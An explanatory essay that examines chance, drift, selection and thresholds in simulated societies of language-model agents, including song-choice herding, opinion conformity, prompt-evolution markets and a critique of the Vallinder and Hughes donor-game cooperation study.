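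Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether a song's later share followed the choices of the first 30 agents. For comparison, they correlated each song's share in the influenced worlds with its share in the independent world, which reflects the song's own appeal.

| Population | Own appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Own appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
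| Humans | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the squared correlations with the final chart are 99.6% for the first 30 agents and 1.4% for the songs' own appeal. The final chart was almost entirely predictable after 30 of 720 agents, and it had little to do with which songs the model favored when choosing alone.

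The case is much weaker for GPT-5. A good song attracts both early and late agents even if nobody copies anyone, so appeal alone can produce a high correlation between early and late choices. The first 30 agents' choices were also not independent, because every agent after the first had seen earlier choices. A better test would be to check whether a song that did unusually well early in one world, compared with the same song in other worlds, also did unusually well later in that world.

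People and models differed most in how their markets changed over time. The researchers split each world's recommendations or downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' own appeal. In 15 of the 16 human markets, the later half matched appeal more closely. The average rank correlation in the human markets rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. For the models, changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Some of the early luck therefore faded in the human markets, while among the models it mostly persisted through the end of the experiment. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that it might still fade in longer sequences.

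The human figures are only a rough benchmark, since people listened to different songs and chose how many to sample. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were also less unpredictable relative to their own independent baseline. The researchers expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to fall as models improve, but they are less sure about harder tasks in which agents can talk, offer incentives or punish one another.

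### One world, ten times

Another experiment gave almost the opposite impression. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one world of 50 agents ten times, for about 700 simulated hours in total. The agents used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and had fixed personas, self-written memories and no assigned goal. They could post publicly, send private messages or talk in groups. The researchers fixed no random seeds, so the runs differed only through random text sampling and its effect on the timing of turns.

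Of 37 measures of each world, 32 were stable across the ten runs. The stable measures included the density of the contact network and the rate at which pairs formed lasting ties. In all ten worlds, agents began by talking to many others and then narrowed their contacts to a few partners.

The test for stability was lenient. A measure passed if its standard deviation across worlds was below 0.71 times its mean. A cooperation rate that ended at 80% in half the runs and 20% in the other half would pass, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points. But the 31 measures that the researchers plotted had a median ratio of 0.17, and none exceeded 0.5, which makes such a split unlikely. The five unstable measures concern whether similar agents connect with one another. Their means are close to zero, so even small variations produce a high ratio.

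Every world also started with the same 50 personas, so the comparison excludes the variation from drawing new founders, which happens in every fresh run of the donor game. With a different set of personas, agents kept about 13 lasting partners each instead of 3.2.

Which pairs formed lasting ties was much less repeatable than the totals. Alisch and colleagues counted a tie as lasting once a pair had been in contact for seven hours in a row. In an average world, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs formed a lasting tie. Across the ten worlds, 544 different pairs formed one at least once, and 370 of those did so in only one world. These counts imply that a pair with a lasting tie in one world had about an 11% chance of forming one in another, compared with 6.6% for a random pair. The characteristics of a pair that stay the same across worlds explain only about 5% of the variance in which ties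 form.

Still, some pairs recurred more often than expected by chance. Twenty-three pairs appeared in four or more worlds, compared with an average of 12.2 when Alisch and colleagues shuffled the partners while preserving how many lasting ties each agent had. In ten worlds run on another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair appeared in four or more, although about two were expected from shuffling.

Not all of the 95% that arose within the runs is path dependence. A lasting tie had about an 81% chance of continuing into the next hour, so few survived a whole day, and much of the effect of early luck may have faded. First contact still had some influence. Pairs whose opening exchanges were similar in emotional tone, and more extreme than usual, formed lasting ties at 1.24 times the ordinary rate. But knowing the tone of these exchanges barely improved predictions of lasting ties based on how much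 the two agents had talked at first contact.

Because the researchers saved complete agent states, they could copy a world and change its history. In one test, they swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, kept their personas the same, and restarted the world. One of the agents sent 1,148 directed messages with the other's history, compared with 53 in an unaltered copy of the world. Accumulated history therefore affects what an agent does next. But each version ran only once, so the results don't show how much identical copies would vary, which is needed to calculate how much of the outcome the saved state explains.

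### How totals can repeat when details do not

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because Hashemi and colleagues mainly track what happens to particular songs, while Alisch and colleagues report stability in totals and rates. A total can be stable because it adds up many independent chance events. If each pair in the 50-agent world independently had a 6.6% chance of forming a lasting tie, the number of ties per world would average 81 with a standard deviation of about 9, but nobody could predict which pairs would form them. Likewise, roughly a hundred of a thousand Pólya urns will end below 10% red, but nobody can predict which ones.

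Feedback can also make an overall pattern repeat across runs. Every island in Arthur's example ends with all its cars on one side of the road, and only the side varies. In the herding experiment, recommendations usually became concentrated on fewer songs, but different worlds favoured different songs. The average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all songs are equally popular, rose from 0.446 in the independent worlds to 0.794 under strong influence.

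The average gift in the donor game combines the choices of twelve agents, but those choices are not independent when the agents have all learned from the same few survivors. If cooperation has a threshold, every run ends up clearly generous or clearly selfish, and chance decides which. The share of a model's societies that turn out generous could then be a stable property of the model under those settings, even though nobody could predict how the next run would end.

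## How chance in early generations becomes lasting

Suppose twelve founders write twelve different strategies that all work equally well. Newcomers copy survivors' strategies word for word, and nobody invents new ones. A strategy is lost permanently once the last agent using it drops out, so after enough generations all twelve agents use the same one. Biologists call this end point *fixation*. Here it results from *drift*, a change in the mix of strategies caused by chance in who survives and whom newcomers copy.

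Since no strategy has an advantage, each founder's strategy has a 1 in 12 chance of taking over. If four founders are generous, generosity takes over in a third of runs and dies out in the rest. Over many runs, the average share of generous agents stays at a third in every generation. Drift makes runs diverge without changing their average, so a steady trend in the average must have another cause.

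### How often a better strategy wins

The Moran process is a standard model that combines drift with selection. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak, 2026) describes a population of *N* individuals in which, at each step, one reproduces and its copy replaces another picked at random. An individual with relative fitness *r* is *r* times as likely to reproduce as an ordinary one.

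A short calculation gives the chance that a single innovator's strategy takes over. When *i* individuals have the new strategy and that number changes, it rises with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and falls with probability 1/(1 + *r*). A rise multiplies (1/*r*)^*i* by 1/*r* and a fall multiplies it by *r*, so on average the quantity does not change:

*r*/(1 + *r*) × 1/*r* + 1/(1 + *r*) × *r* = 1.

It starts at 1/*r*, and it ends at 1 if the strategy dies out or at 1/*r*^*N* if the strategy takes over. If ρ is the probability of a takeover, then 1/*r* = (1 − ρ) + ρ/*r*^*N*, which gives

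ρ = (1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*^*N*).

For a neutral strategy, with *r* = 1, the probability is 1/*N*.

| Relative fitness of one innovator | Takes over 12 agents | Takes over 120 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4% | 0.00004% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In small groups, a strategy may win mostly by luck. In a group of twelve, a strategy that is 10% better than the rest still disappears 87% of the time, and one that is 10% worse takes over about half as often as a neutral one. Among 120 agents, the worse strategy would almost never take over.

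Cooperative strategies can be especially vulnerable while they are rare. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives the example of a population of 100 in which one player uses tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. It takes over with probability 0.013, barely above the 0.01 expected for a neutral strategy, because a lone conditional cooperator has nobody to cooperate with.

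The formula is only a rough guide to the donor game, where no strategy has a fixed *r* because an agent's success depends on the other agents' strategies. The game also replaces six agents at once, so a slightly better strategy is lost if unlucky pairings leave the agent using it in seventh place.

### How quickly founders' differences disappear

Diversity here means the chance that two different agents, picked at random, trace their strategies to different founders. It starts at 100%. If twelve newcomers replaced the whole group at each turnover, each copying one of six parents at random, two agents would share a parent one time in six. Diversity would then shrink by a sixth per turnover, and about 16% would remain after ten, since (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.16.

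The donor game loses diversity more slowly because the six survivors stay on. Of the 66 pairs of agents, 15 consist of two survivors, who cannot have copied the same parent in that turnover. The other 51 pairs include a newcomer, and under plain copying they share a parent one time in six. Each turnover therefore removes 51/66 × 1/6, or 12.9%, of the remaining diversity. Ten generations involve nine turnovers, which would leave 29% of the original diversity if survival were random. Selection would usually speed up this loss.

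Early luck can also have a larger effect later, even if the mix of strategies within each group stays much the same. *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics* (2011) models populations that grow from a few founders, in which groups that happen to start with more cooperators become larger. Cooperators' share of the total population therefore rises for a while, most strongly when the founding groups are smallest. The donor game has a fixed number of agents, but gifts compound, so a few generous runs can similarly dominate an average of final units.

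### What changes when newcomers blend advice

Newcomers in the donor game learn from all six survivors, so after even one turnover it makes little sense to trace each strategy to a single founder.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) analyses how averaging affects drift in a naming game, in which agents repeatedly choose a label for the same object and no label is correct. In Tanaka's mathematical model, each agent has a probability for every label. A speaker sends a message, and the listener moves its own probabilities part of the way towards it. If the message contains the speaker's full probabilities, the group's average stays the same in expectation and disagreement shrinks. If the message contains only *m* labels drawn from those probabilities, the draws add noise, which causes extra drift proportional to 1/*m*. Groups of four GPT-4o agents followed this pattern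 as *m* rose from 1 to 4.

The same reasoning applies roughly to the donor game. Suppose founders' opening gifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, survival is random, and every newcomer opens with the average of the six survivors' gifts. The variance among agents then falls by an average of 55% at each turnover, compared with 13% under plain copying. By generation ten, the drift in the group's average opening gift has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, versus 8.1 under copying.

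Blending thus weakens drift and concentrates it in the early generations. About 79% of the variance that drift adds to the group's average comes from the first two turnovers, because after that the agents are so similar that which of them survive hardly matters. The average the group has reached by then tends to persist.

Real newcomers also add their own variation. If each independently differs from the survivors' average by about 10 points, the six together shift the group's average by about 2 points per turnover, and this source of drift does not fade.

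Averaging is a better model of how newcomers inherit numbers than of how they inherit ideas. If one survivor opens with 80% and five open with 50%, the average is 55%, and the unusual strategy is mostly lost. But if one survivor has a rule for refusing free riders, all six newcomers can adopt it at once. A useful rule can therefore spread much faster than in the Moran process, provided its author survives long enough for others to read it.

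### Why cooperation can have a threshold

Drift alone does not push a run toward any particular outcome. Conditional cooperators, who give only to players with a good reputation, can create two outcomes that runs tend toward, because the value of a good reputation depends on how many other players consider reputation when deciding whether to give.

Suppose a gift costs the donor *c* and gives the recipient *b*, and a share *z* of players are conditional cooperators while the rest never give. A donor who keeps a good reputation gains *b* in a later round if the next donor is a conditional cooperator, which happens with probability *z*. Protecting that reputation is worth its cost if

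*zb* > *c*, or *z* > *c*/*b*.

When conditional cooperators make up more than a threshold share of the population, they earn more than defectors and become more common, which makes reputation more valuable still. Below that threshold, they earn less and die out. Societies of conditional cooperators and of defectors are both stable, and the starting mix determines which one emerges.

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, found the same threshold, *c*/*b*, under four common rules for judging donors. It is one half when gifts double in value, as in the donor game, and would be one third if they tripled. A fifth rule leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient has a bad one. Under this rule, the threshold approaches zero as mistakes in judging become rarer, because conditional cooperators can refuse to give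 to defectors without losing their good reputation.

These results hold for very large populations in which everyone knows everyone's reputation and players either give or don't. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, donors see a short trace of past behavior, choose any amount to give, and compete for rank. The theory makes the threshold that Vallinder and Hughes suspect plausible, but because of these differences it can't be used to predict where that threshold lies.

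In a small group, chance can easily decide on which side of a threshold a run starts. Suppose each founder is independently generous with probability 0.6, and cooperation grows only if at least half the founders are generous. With 12 founders, the probability of falling short is the chance of five or fewer generous ones:

Σ_{k=0}^{5} (12 choose *k*) 0.6^*k* 0.4^(12 − *k*) = 0.158.

| Chance that a founder is generous | 12 founders fall short | 120 founders fall short |
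|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 4% | less than 0.01% |

If the model writes a generous strategy with probability 0.6, about one run in six would still collapse when the founding group is small, compared with about one in a hundred with 120 founders. If the probability is 0.4, a third of small groups would cooperate by chance, while nearly all large ones would fail to.

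A run that starts above the threshold can still fail. If seven of twelve founders are generous and six survive at random, generous agents are a minority among the survivors 12% of the time. Chance in the first turnover can therefore erase a run's early advantage, especially if the run started close to the threshold.

### Thresholds in groups of language models

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) observed a threshold directly, though for opinions rather than cooperation. Each simulation started with 50 copies of a model, divided between two opposing views in a chosen split. The software repeatedly picked an agent, showed it all the others' current views and asked which view it supported. The researchers ran 25 simulations from each of seven starting splits.

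On one question about gender, Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided always moved towards the same view. When only 30% of agents started with that view, some runs ended near full agreement on it and others near full agreement on its opposite, even though the runs were otherwise identical. When only 10% started with it, nearly every run ended on the opposite side. Gemma did not show such a threshold on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, and neither did Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question. In each case, every run ended on the same side whatever the starting split.

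A simple formula explains the difference. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first view minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first view is close to

½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and *h* measures the model's own preference. For example, with β = 2 and no preference, the threshold is an even split. With a mild preference of *h* = 0.1, the first view needs only about 40% support to win, but the group can still settle with nearly everyone on the other side. With *h* = 0.3, the second stable state disappears, and the first view wins from any start. A bias in the model can thus move a threshold or remove it.

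De Marzo and colleagues fitted the formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs had two stable outcomes for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. Whether a threshold exists therefore depends on the model and the subject, and a threshold found for one model in the donor game would be weak evidence about other models.

Evidence from cooperation games is less direct. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports that models playing an investment game typically began by contributing about 55%, and contributions declined over ten rounds. When 10% of the group were committed cooperators, the decline stopped, and at 20%, contributions grew. In a group of twelve, those shares are about one or two agents, so a couple of unusually generous founders could plausibly change the direction of a run. However, the study fitted straight-line trends, which can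 show a change in direction but not that the game has two stable outcomes.

Models also differ widely in how easily committed agents can overturn an established convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) tested older models in naming games and found that the share of committed agents needed to replace a convention ranged from 2% of the group for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat.

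### How mutation bias moves every run the same way

A model may have a *mutation bias*, a tendency to make strategies more generous, or more cautious, each time it rewrites them, regardless of which strategies have been succeeding. Unlike drift, this bias shifts the average across runs, so it is easy to confuse with selection.

The two can be separated by simple bookkeeping. Let *O* be the average opening gift in one generation's strategies, *S* the average among the six survivors and *W* the average among the six newcomers. The next generation's average is (*S* + *W*)/2, so the change is

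(*S* − *O*) + ½(*W* − *S*).

The first term is the effect of who survived, through either selection or luck. The second is the effect of rewriting.

Suppose newcomers always open 4 points higher than the survivors they learned from. The group's average then rises by 2 points per turnover, from 50% to 68% over nine turnovers, even if survival is random. An observer would see cooperation increase in every run and might conclude that generous agents survive more often. If instead the survivors are always 2 points less generous than their generation, selection against generosity exactly cancels the newcomers' bias. The average stays at 50%, and the observer would see no sign of either effect.

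Vallinder and Hughes list mutation bias as one possible explanation of their results. In the best-performing run of each model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. They call this evidence anecdotal. Newcomers also saw each survivor's score, so a more generous newcomer may have been imitating success instead of following a fixed tendency.

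Whether a weak bias decides the outcome depends on the size of the group. In Tanaka's naming game with two labels, groups of eight GPT-4o agents settled on different labels in different runs, while groups of 800 always chose "Cat". According to Tanaka's approximation, the favoured label wins from an even start with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mNh*/α)),

where *N* is the number of agents, *m* is the number of labels in each message, α is how far a listener moves towards the message, and *h* is the strength of the bias. If the bias raises the odds of saying one label by 1% (*h* = 0.01), with one label per message and α = 0.5, that label wins in 54% of groups of eight and almost every group of 800. Five small runs could easily miss such a bias altogether.

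Flint, Aiello and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), using simulations based on choice probabilities measured from four models. Among the group sizes they compared for GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs ending on the favoured word rose from 63% in the smallest to 100% in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

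Their results also suggest that asking a model for one strategy at a time is a poor way to measure its bias. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent prefers one word, but groups of six or more tend to settle on the other. A group can develop a preference even if its agents start with none, because a model may react differently to agreement on one word than to agreement on the other. A donor-game model might likewise write cautious founding strategies but make other agents' strategies more generous when it rewrites them.

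### A market experiment with a neutral control

The direct way to detect mutation bias is a *neutral control*, a set of runs in which survivors and parents are picked at random. Strategies still vary and pass to newcomers, but success doesn't affect which ones spread. Drift should average out over many runs, so any steady trend must come from rewriting.

Pilgrim and colleagues included such a control in their market experiment, which tested arithmetic rather than cooperation. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved one problem per round for 25 rounds, each involving two products of five-digit numbers. The agents did not interact and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The founders' prompts were 20 rewrites of the same plain instruction. The researchers ran each of three conditions ten times.

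In both markets, agents started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The accuracy market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. The token market charged one unit per token of output and did not penalize wrong answers, so only answers shorter than 100 tokens made a profit. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that rewrote the prompt was told only to vary it and was given no information about the market. The neutral control had no money. Two random agents left each round, and each newcomer's parent could be any agent in the population.

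| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with descendants in round 25 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest founding family's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

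Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Every run in the accuracy market finished at least as accurate as every run in the token market. Accuracy fell in the token market even though nothing there rewarded mistakes. Agents that wrote out less of their working used fewer tokens and made more errors, and the correlation between accuracy and token use across all 1,751 agents was 0.82.

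The neutral control changes how large the effects of selection appear. Accuracy rose by 29 points there without any reward. Judged only by its starting point, the accuracy market gained 57 points, but it finished just 27 points above the control. The token market lost 27 points from its start and finished 57 points below the control. If the rise in the control was mutation bias, the same bias mimicked selection in one market and hid much of it in the other. (These subtractions are rough, because the bias may work differently on prompts that selection has already changed.)

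The rise in the control might still have been due to chance. Treating each run as one observation, Pilgrim and colleagues obtained a *p*-value of 0.039, which became 0.117 after they adjusted for twelve tests. Ten runs were too few to establish a mutation bias, but a rise of 29 points is hardly evidence against one. Final accuracy in both markets did differ significantly from the control (adjusted *p* = 0.041 and 0.005), as did token use in the token market. The accuracy market's higher token use was not significantly different from the control (*p* = 0.212), and much of it may have arisen because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate.

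The family trees show fixation, with all 20 final agents descended from one founder, in 8 of the 10 token-market runs and none of the 10 neutral runs. Drift would not have produced this in 25 rounds. In a neutral Moran process, a single founder's descendants take over after (*N* − 1)² replacements on average, which is 361 for 20 agents, or about 180 rounds at two replacements per round. After 25 rounds, random replacement should leave roughly six founding families, close to the 6.7 that the researchers counted.

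Selection is probably the main reason for the difference, but it may not be the only one. Newcomers in the markets had five possible parents, while those in the control had the whole population. A smaller pool of parents makes families disappear faster, even if the pool is chosen at random. A control that drew parents from five random agents would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of pool size.

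Fixation of one family also did not make the result unpredictable. Accuracy collapsed throughout the token market, even though each run had its own founders and chance helped decide whose descendants took over. Selection led to terse prompts whatever the starting point. Path dependence requires the winning lines to behave differently from one run to another, as they might in a cooperation game where generous and selfish societies are both stable.

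A neutral control for the donor game would have to pick the six survivors at random and also hide or shuffle their scores. If newcomers could see the scores, the model might favour the advice of the richest survivors and so bring selection back in. As another test, Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing the strategies that new agents write when the rest of the population stays fixed. A researcher could show the model the same six strategies a hundred times and measure how far, and in which direction, the rewritten versions move. This requires no complete runs, and each reply is a separate observation. Repeating the test with selfish, mixed and generous advice would show whether the bias is constant or depends on what the model reads.

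## The donor game study, run by run

Vallinder and Hughes ran the donor game five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all models from 2024. On average, only Claude's societies grew richer over the ten generations, but strong cooperation developed in only three of its five runs. Several Gemini runs became more cooperative for a while and then fell back, which Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash". All five GPT-4o runs declined slightly.

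The models' scores differ so much that each model needs its own chart. Claude's axis runs to about 6,000 units per agent, Gemini's to 600 and GPT-4o's to 40. An agent in a society that never gives finishes with 10. GPT-4o cooperated least, but its runs are the most alike, so it is much easier to predict how a GPT-4o society will develop than a Claude or Gemini one.

The printed strategies illustrate what changed. One Claude founder starts by giving 40%, then gives the average of the donations in the trace, never less than 10% or more than 70%. A Claude agent from generation ten starts at 62%, then gives a weighted average of the trace plus 19 points, up to a maximum of 89%. If all twelve agents followed the core of this rule, gifts would reach 89% by the third round. A GPT-4o founder starts at 20%, while a GPT-4o agent from generation ten starts at 6% and gives more only after seeing somebody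 give more than half. If every agent did that, gifts would stay at 6%. Some of the added detail has no effect: the later Claude strategy also calls for larger gifts in the last 14% of rounds, but no agent knows how many rounds there are.

Vallinder and Hughes examined the best run of each model to find out why Claude did better. More generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes take this as a sign that Claude's society rewarded givers, but they call the effect quite weak. Chance could also explain the Claude result, since a fair coin tossed ten times lands heads six or more times in 38% of cases. Comparing the best Claude run with the two failed ones would be a better way to find out why Claude runs succeed, because it would hold the model constant and show what went differently.

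### How final units magnify differences

The charts show final units, in which compounding makes equal changes in generosity look very unequal. If every donor gives the same share *d*, donors with *x* and recipients with *y* are followed by donors with *y* + 2*dx* and recipients with (1 − *d*)*x*. Once both stocks grow by the same factor *g* per round, these two equations give *g*² = 2*dg* + (1 − *d*), so

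*g* = *d* + √(*d*² + 1 − *d*).

At 44% the stocks grow by a factor of 1.308 per round, and at 54% by 1.407. Over 12 rounds this difference compounds to a factor of (1.407/1.308)^12, or about 2.4. Calculating round by round from 10 units each gives 238 and 554 units, a factor of 2.3. This is slightly lower because the two stocks start out equal and take a few rounds to reach steady growth.

The same method confirms the maximum of 30,720 that Vallinder and Hughes state. If everybody gives everything, a recipient in the first round goes from 10 units to 30, and that amount then doubles in each of the remaining 11 rounds to reach 61,440. Only half the agents end with anything, so the average is 30,720.

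Scores in units can be a misleading measure of how much agents' generosity changes. In the printed strategies, the opening gift rises from 40% to 62% for Claude and falls from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. If agents gave these shares throughout the game, Claude's score would rise from 172 to 1,109 units, while GPT-4o's would fall from 37 to 14. Claude's gain is about 40 times GPT-4o's loss, though its change in generosity is only about one and a half times as large in percentage points. Vallinder and Hughes call GPT-4o's decline tiny in absolute terms, which is true of its score but may not be true of its behaviour. A crash in Gemini's score could also reflect a milder change in behaviour, since a drop in giving from 55% to 45% is enough to cut the score from 604 to 259.

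Averages over runs have the same problem. If two of five runs end with donors giving 10% and three end with donors giving 80%, the average score is about 3,260 units. Raising the 10% runs to 30% would increase the average by less than 1%, while raising the 80% runs to 85% would increase it by 55%, so the average in effect measures how rich the successful runs became.

Donation shares avoid this, because a ten-point difference counts the same at any level of giving. Logarithms of final units do nearly as well. Ten extra points of giving add between 0.05 and 0.08 to the natural logarithm of *g*, however generous the society is. Shares also allow comparisons between versions of the game. Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2, and found the same broad pattern across the three models. The scores from these two versions cannot be compared, because the highest possible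 score is 1,081 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3.

### The punishment variant

In a second experiment, donors could also spend *x* units to take 2*x* from the recipient. Laboratory studies have found that such costly punishment helps groups of people cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes again ran each model five times.

| Model | Five runs without punishment | Five runs with punishment | Encounters with punishment |
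|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three grew, two failed | More runs grew, still with large variation | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Several rose and then crashed | Much poorer | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | All declined slightly | Little change, slightly more variation | 1.65% |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to achieve higher scores. But the Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs. So few punishments can hardly have disciplined the free riders. The option to punish may have worked as a threat, since the prompt reminded donors that others might punish them too. To test that, a researcher could keep the reminder and disable the punishment.

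The improvement with punishment may also be luck. Three of the five Claude runs without punishment succeeded, so "more runs" means four or five of the runs with it. Even if all five succeeded, the two failures among the ten Claude runs would both fall in the group without punishment 22% of the time by chance.

Gemini's losses are easier to explain. Each punishment destroys three times what the donor spends on it, and units lost early cannot grow in later rounds. Gemini agents punished in about one encounter in seven, and their scores fell from hundreds of units to tens. Punishment directly caused some of that fall. Donation shares would show whether the agents also became less willing to give.

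### "Reliably" and "not guaranteed"

Vallinder and Hughes write in the discussion section of their 2024 paper that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "reliably generates cooperative communities", especially with punishment, but in the results section they write that Claude's success "is not guaranteed". Both statements are based on the same runs. The second describes the basic game better, because two of the five runs failed, and three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

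The paper also uses the word "reliable" beside the chart of averages, where Claude's line climbs and the other two stay flat. Read charitably, the word may mean only that Claude's average rose there by more than its standard error. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model is likely to read it as a guarantee about the next run.

Vallinder and Hughes became more careful in the 2025 conference version. They describe an "overall trend" towards cooperation for Claude and substantial variance across runs, and they no longer use the word "reliably". In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder says that cooperation increased "often, though not always". Others kept the stronger claim. The Decoder's press report, *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds*, says that Claude "consistently" develops stable cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues,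 summarising the study in 2026, write that cooperation increases with Claude but "not reliably" with Gemini, which suggests that it does so reliably with Claude.

### The threshold argument

Vallinder and Hughes noticed that the two failed Claude runs had the least generous founding generations.

| Average donation in the founding generation | Final units if every donor always gave this share | What happened by generation ten |
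|---|---|---|
| 44% | 238 | Cooperation failed |
| 47% | 306 | Cooperation failed |
| 50% | 394 | Cooperation grew |
| 53% | 509 | Cooperation grew |
| 54% | 554 | Cooperation grew |

This pattern is the basis for their suggested threshold, below which a society would be "doomed to mutual defection". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Claude societies end in one of two states, cooperative or not.
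2. The societies that ended up cooperative had more generous founders.
3. The founders' generosity produced the difference, and not luck or some other feature of the runs.
4. The effect changes direction at some level, so that cooperation grows above it and shrinks below it.

Five runs can't establish that there are two end states, and measuring results in final units can make a continuum look like two separate groups. If there were no threshold, each extra percentage point the founders give might lead to three extra points by generation ten. Founders who give 44% might then lead to a society that gives 45%, and founders who give 54% to one that gives 75%. The scores would be 259 and about 3,480. On a chart scaled to thousands, the first run would look like a failure and the second like a success, even though founders between 44% and 54% would have produced every outcome in between.

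The two runs that failed were the two with the lowest founding donations. There are ten ways to choose two of five runs, so this match would arise by chance one time in ten even if founders had no influence. That would be weak evidence even if the pattern had been predicted in advance, and Vallinder and Hughes noticed it afterwards. They might equally have noticed that the failed runs ranked lowest by the largest opening gift, the spread of gifts or the length of the strategies. With five unrelated features, the chance that the failed runs rank lowest on at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

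Theory makes it plausible that the starting mix matters, which is a reason to take the pattern more seriously than those odds suggest. But even if the link is real, the founding average may not be the cause, because it covers the whole first generation, including rounds in which agents were already responding to one another. Two of the Claude founders' strategies open by giving 40%. One then gives the average of the trace, so a society using only that rule would stay at 40%. The other gives the average plus 10 points, so a society using only that rule would be giving 99% by round 12. A high founding average may therefore be a sign that the founders wrote rules of the second kind. Newcomers would inherit those rules, which could keep cooperation growing whatever level it started from.

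The other models' results count against a single threshold above which cooperation grows. In the best runs, Claude's founders were not much more generous than Gemini's, yet cooperation never took off in Gemini's societies. In several Gemini runs, cooperation also rose and then crashed, which should not happen if it keeps growing once it passes a threshold. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that when he gave every agent the same pro-cooperation personality, GPT-4o cooperated far more, but he never saw its cooperation increase from one generation to the next. These trials were not systematic, but they suggest that a generous start is not enough, and that a model must also write rules that reward generosity and improve on them.

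He also describes a variation in which a mixed society started with four agents of each model and added two of each per generation. It scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. These scores fit two explanations. There could be a threshold, with GPT-4o's founders pulling the starting level below it. Vallinder's explanation is that the GPT-4o agents exploited the others at first and the others then became less generous.

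How the agents judge one another is also unclear. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the trace from three steps to one, cooperation grew less for Claude and not at all for Gemini. Hughes says in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that, in preliminary tests, Claude seemed to treat justified and selfish refusals alike. The longer trace may therefore help mainly by giving agents a better idea of how generous the whole group is, rather than by helping them tell the two kinds of refusal apart. In that case, the simple theoretical threshold, *c*/*b*, does not describe the kind of society these agents formed.

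### Ten further runs

The ten additional Claude runs charted in the supplementary material could test the threshold, which Vallinder and Hughes formulated from the original five. However, they do not discuss the ten runs in the text or state how many succeeded or what their founders gave. Founding donations are also hard to read accurately from the chart, which plots units on a scale that runs to 6,000. The difference between founders who give 47% and founders who give 50% is about 88 units, or 1.5% of the scale's height.

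The missing founding averages would help test whether there is a threshold. The five known averages have a mean of 49.6% and a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If other runs vary in the same way and the threshold lies between 47% and 50%, then between 46% and 73% of Claude runs should start above it, or roughly five to seven successes in ten. That count alone would be weak evidence, since three successes in five already suggest a similar rate. Knowing whether the runs with the least generous founders were the ones that failed could be much stronger evidence. If four of the ten runs failed and those four had the least generous founders, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 210. Because the hypothesis came first, this would not be a pattern picked out from many after the fact.

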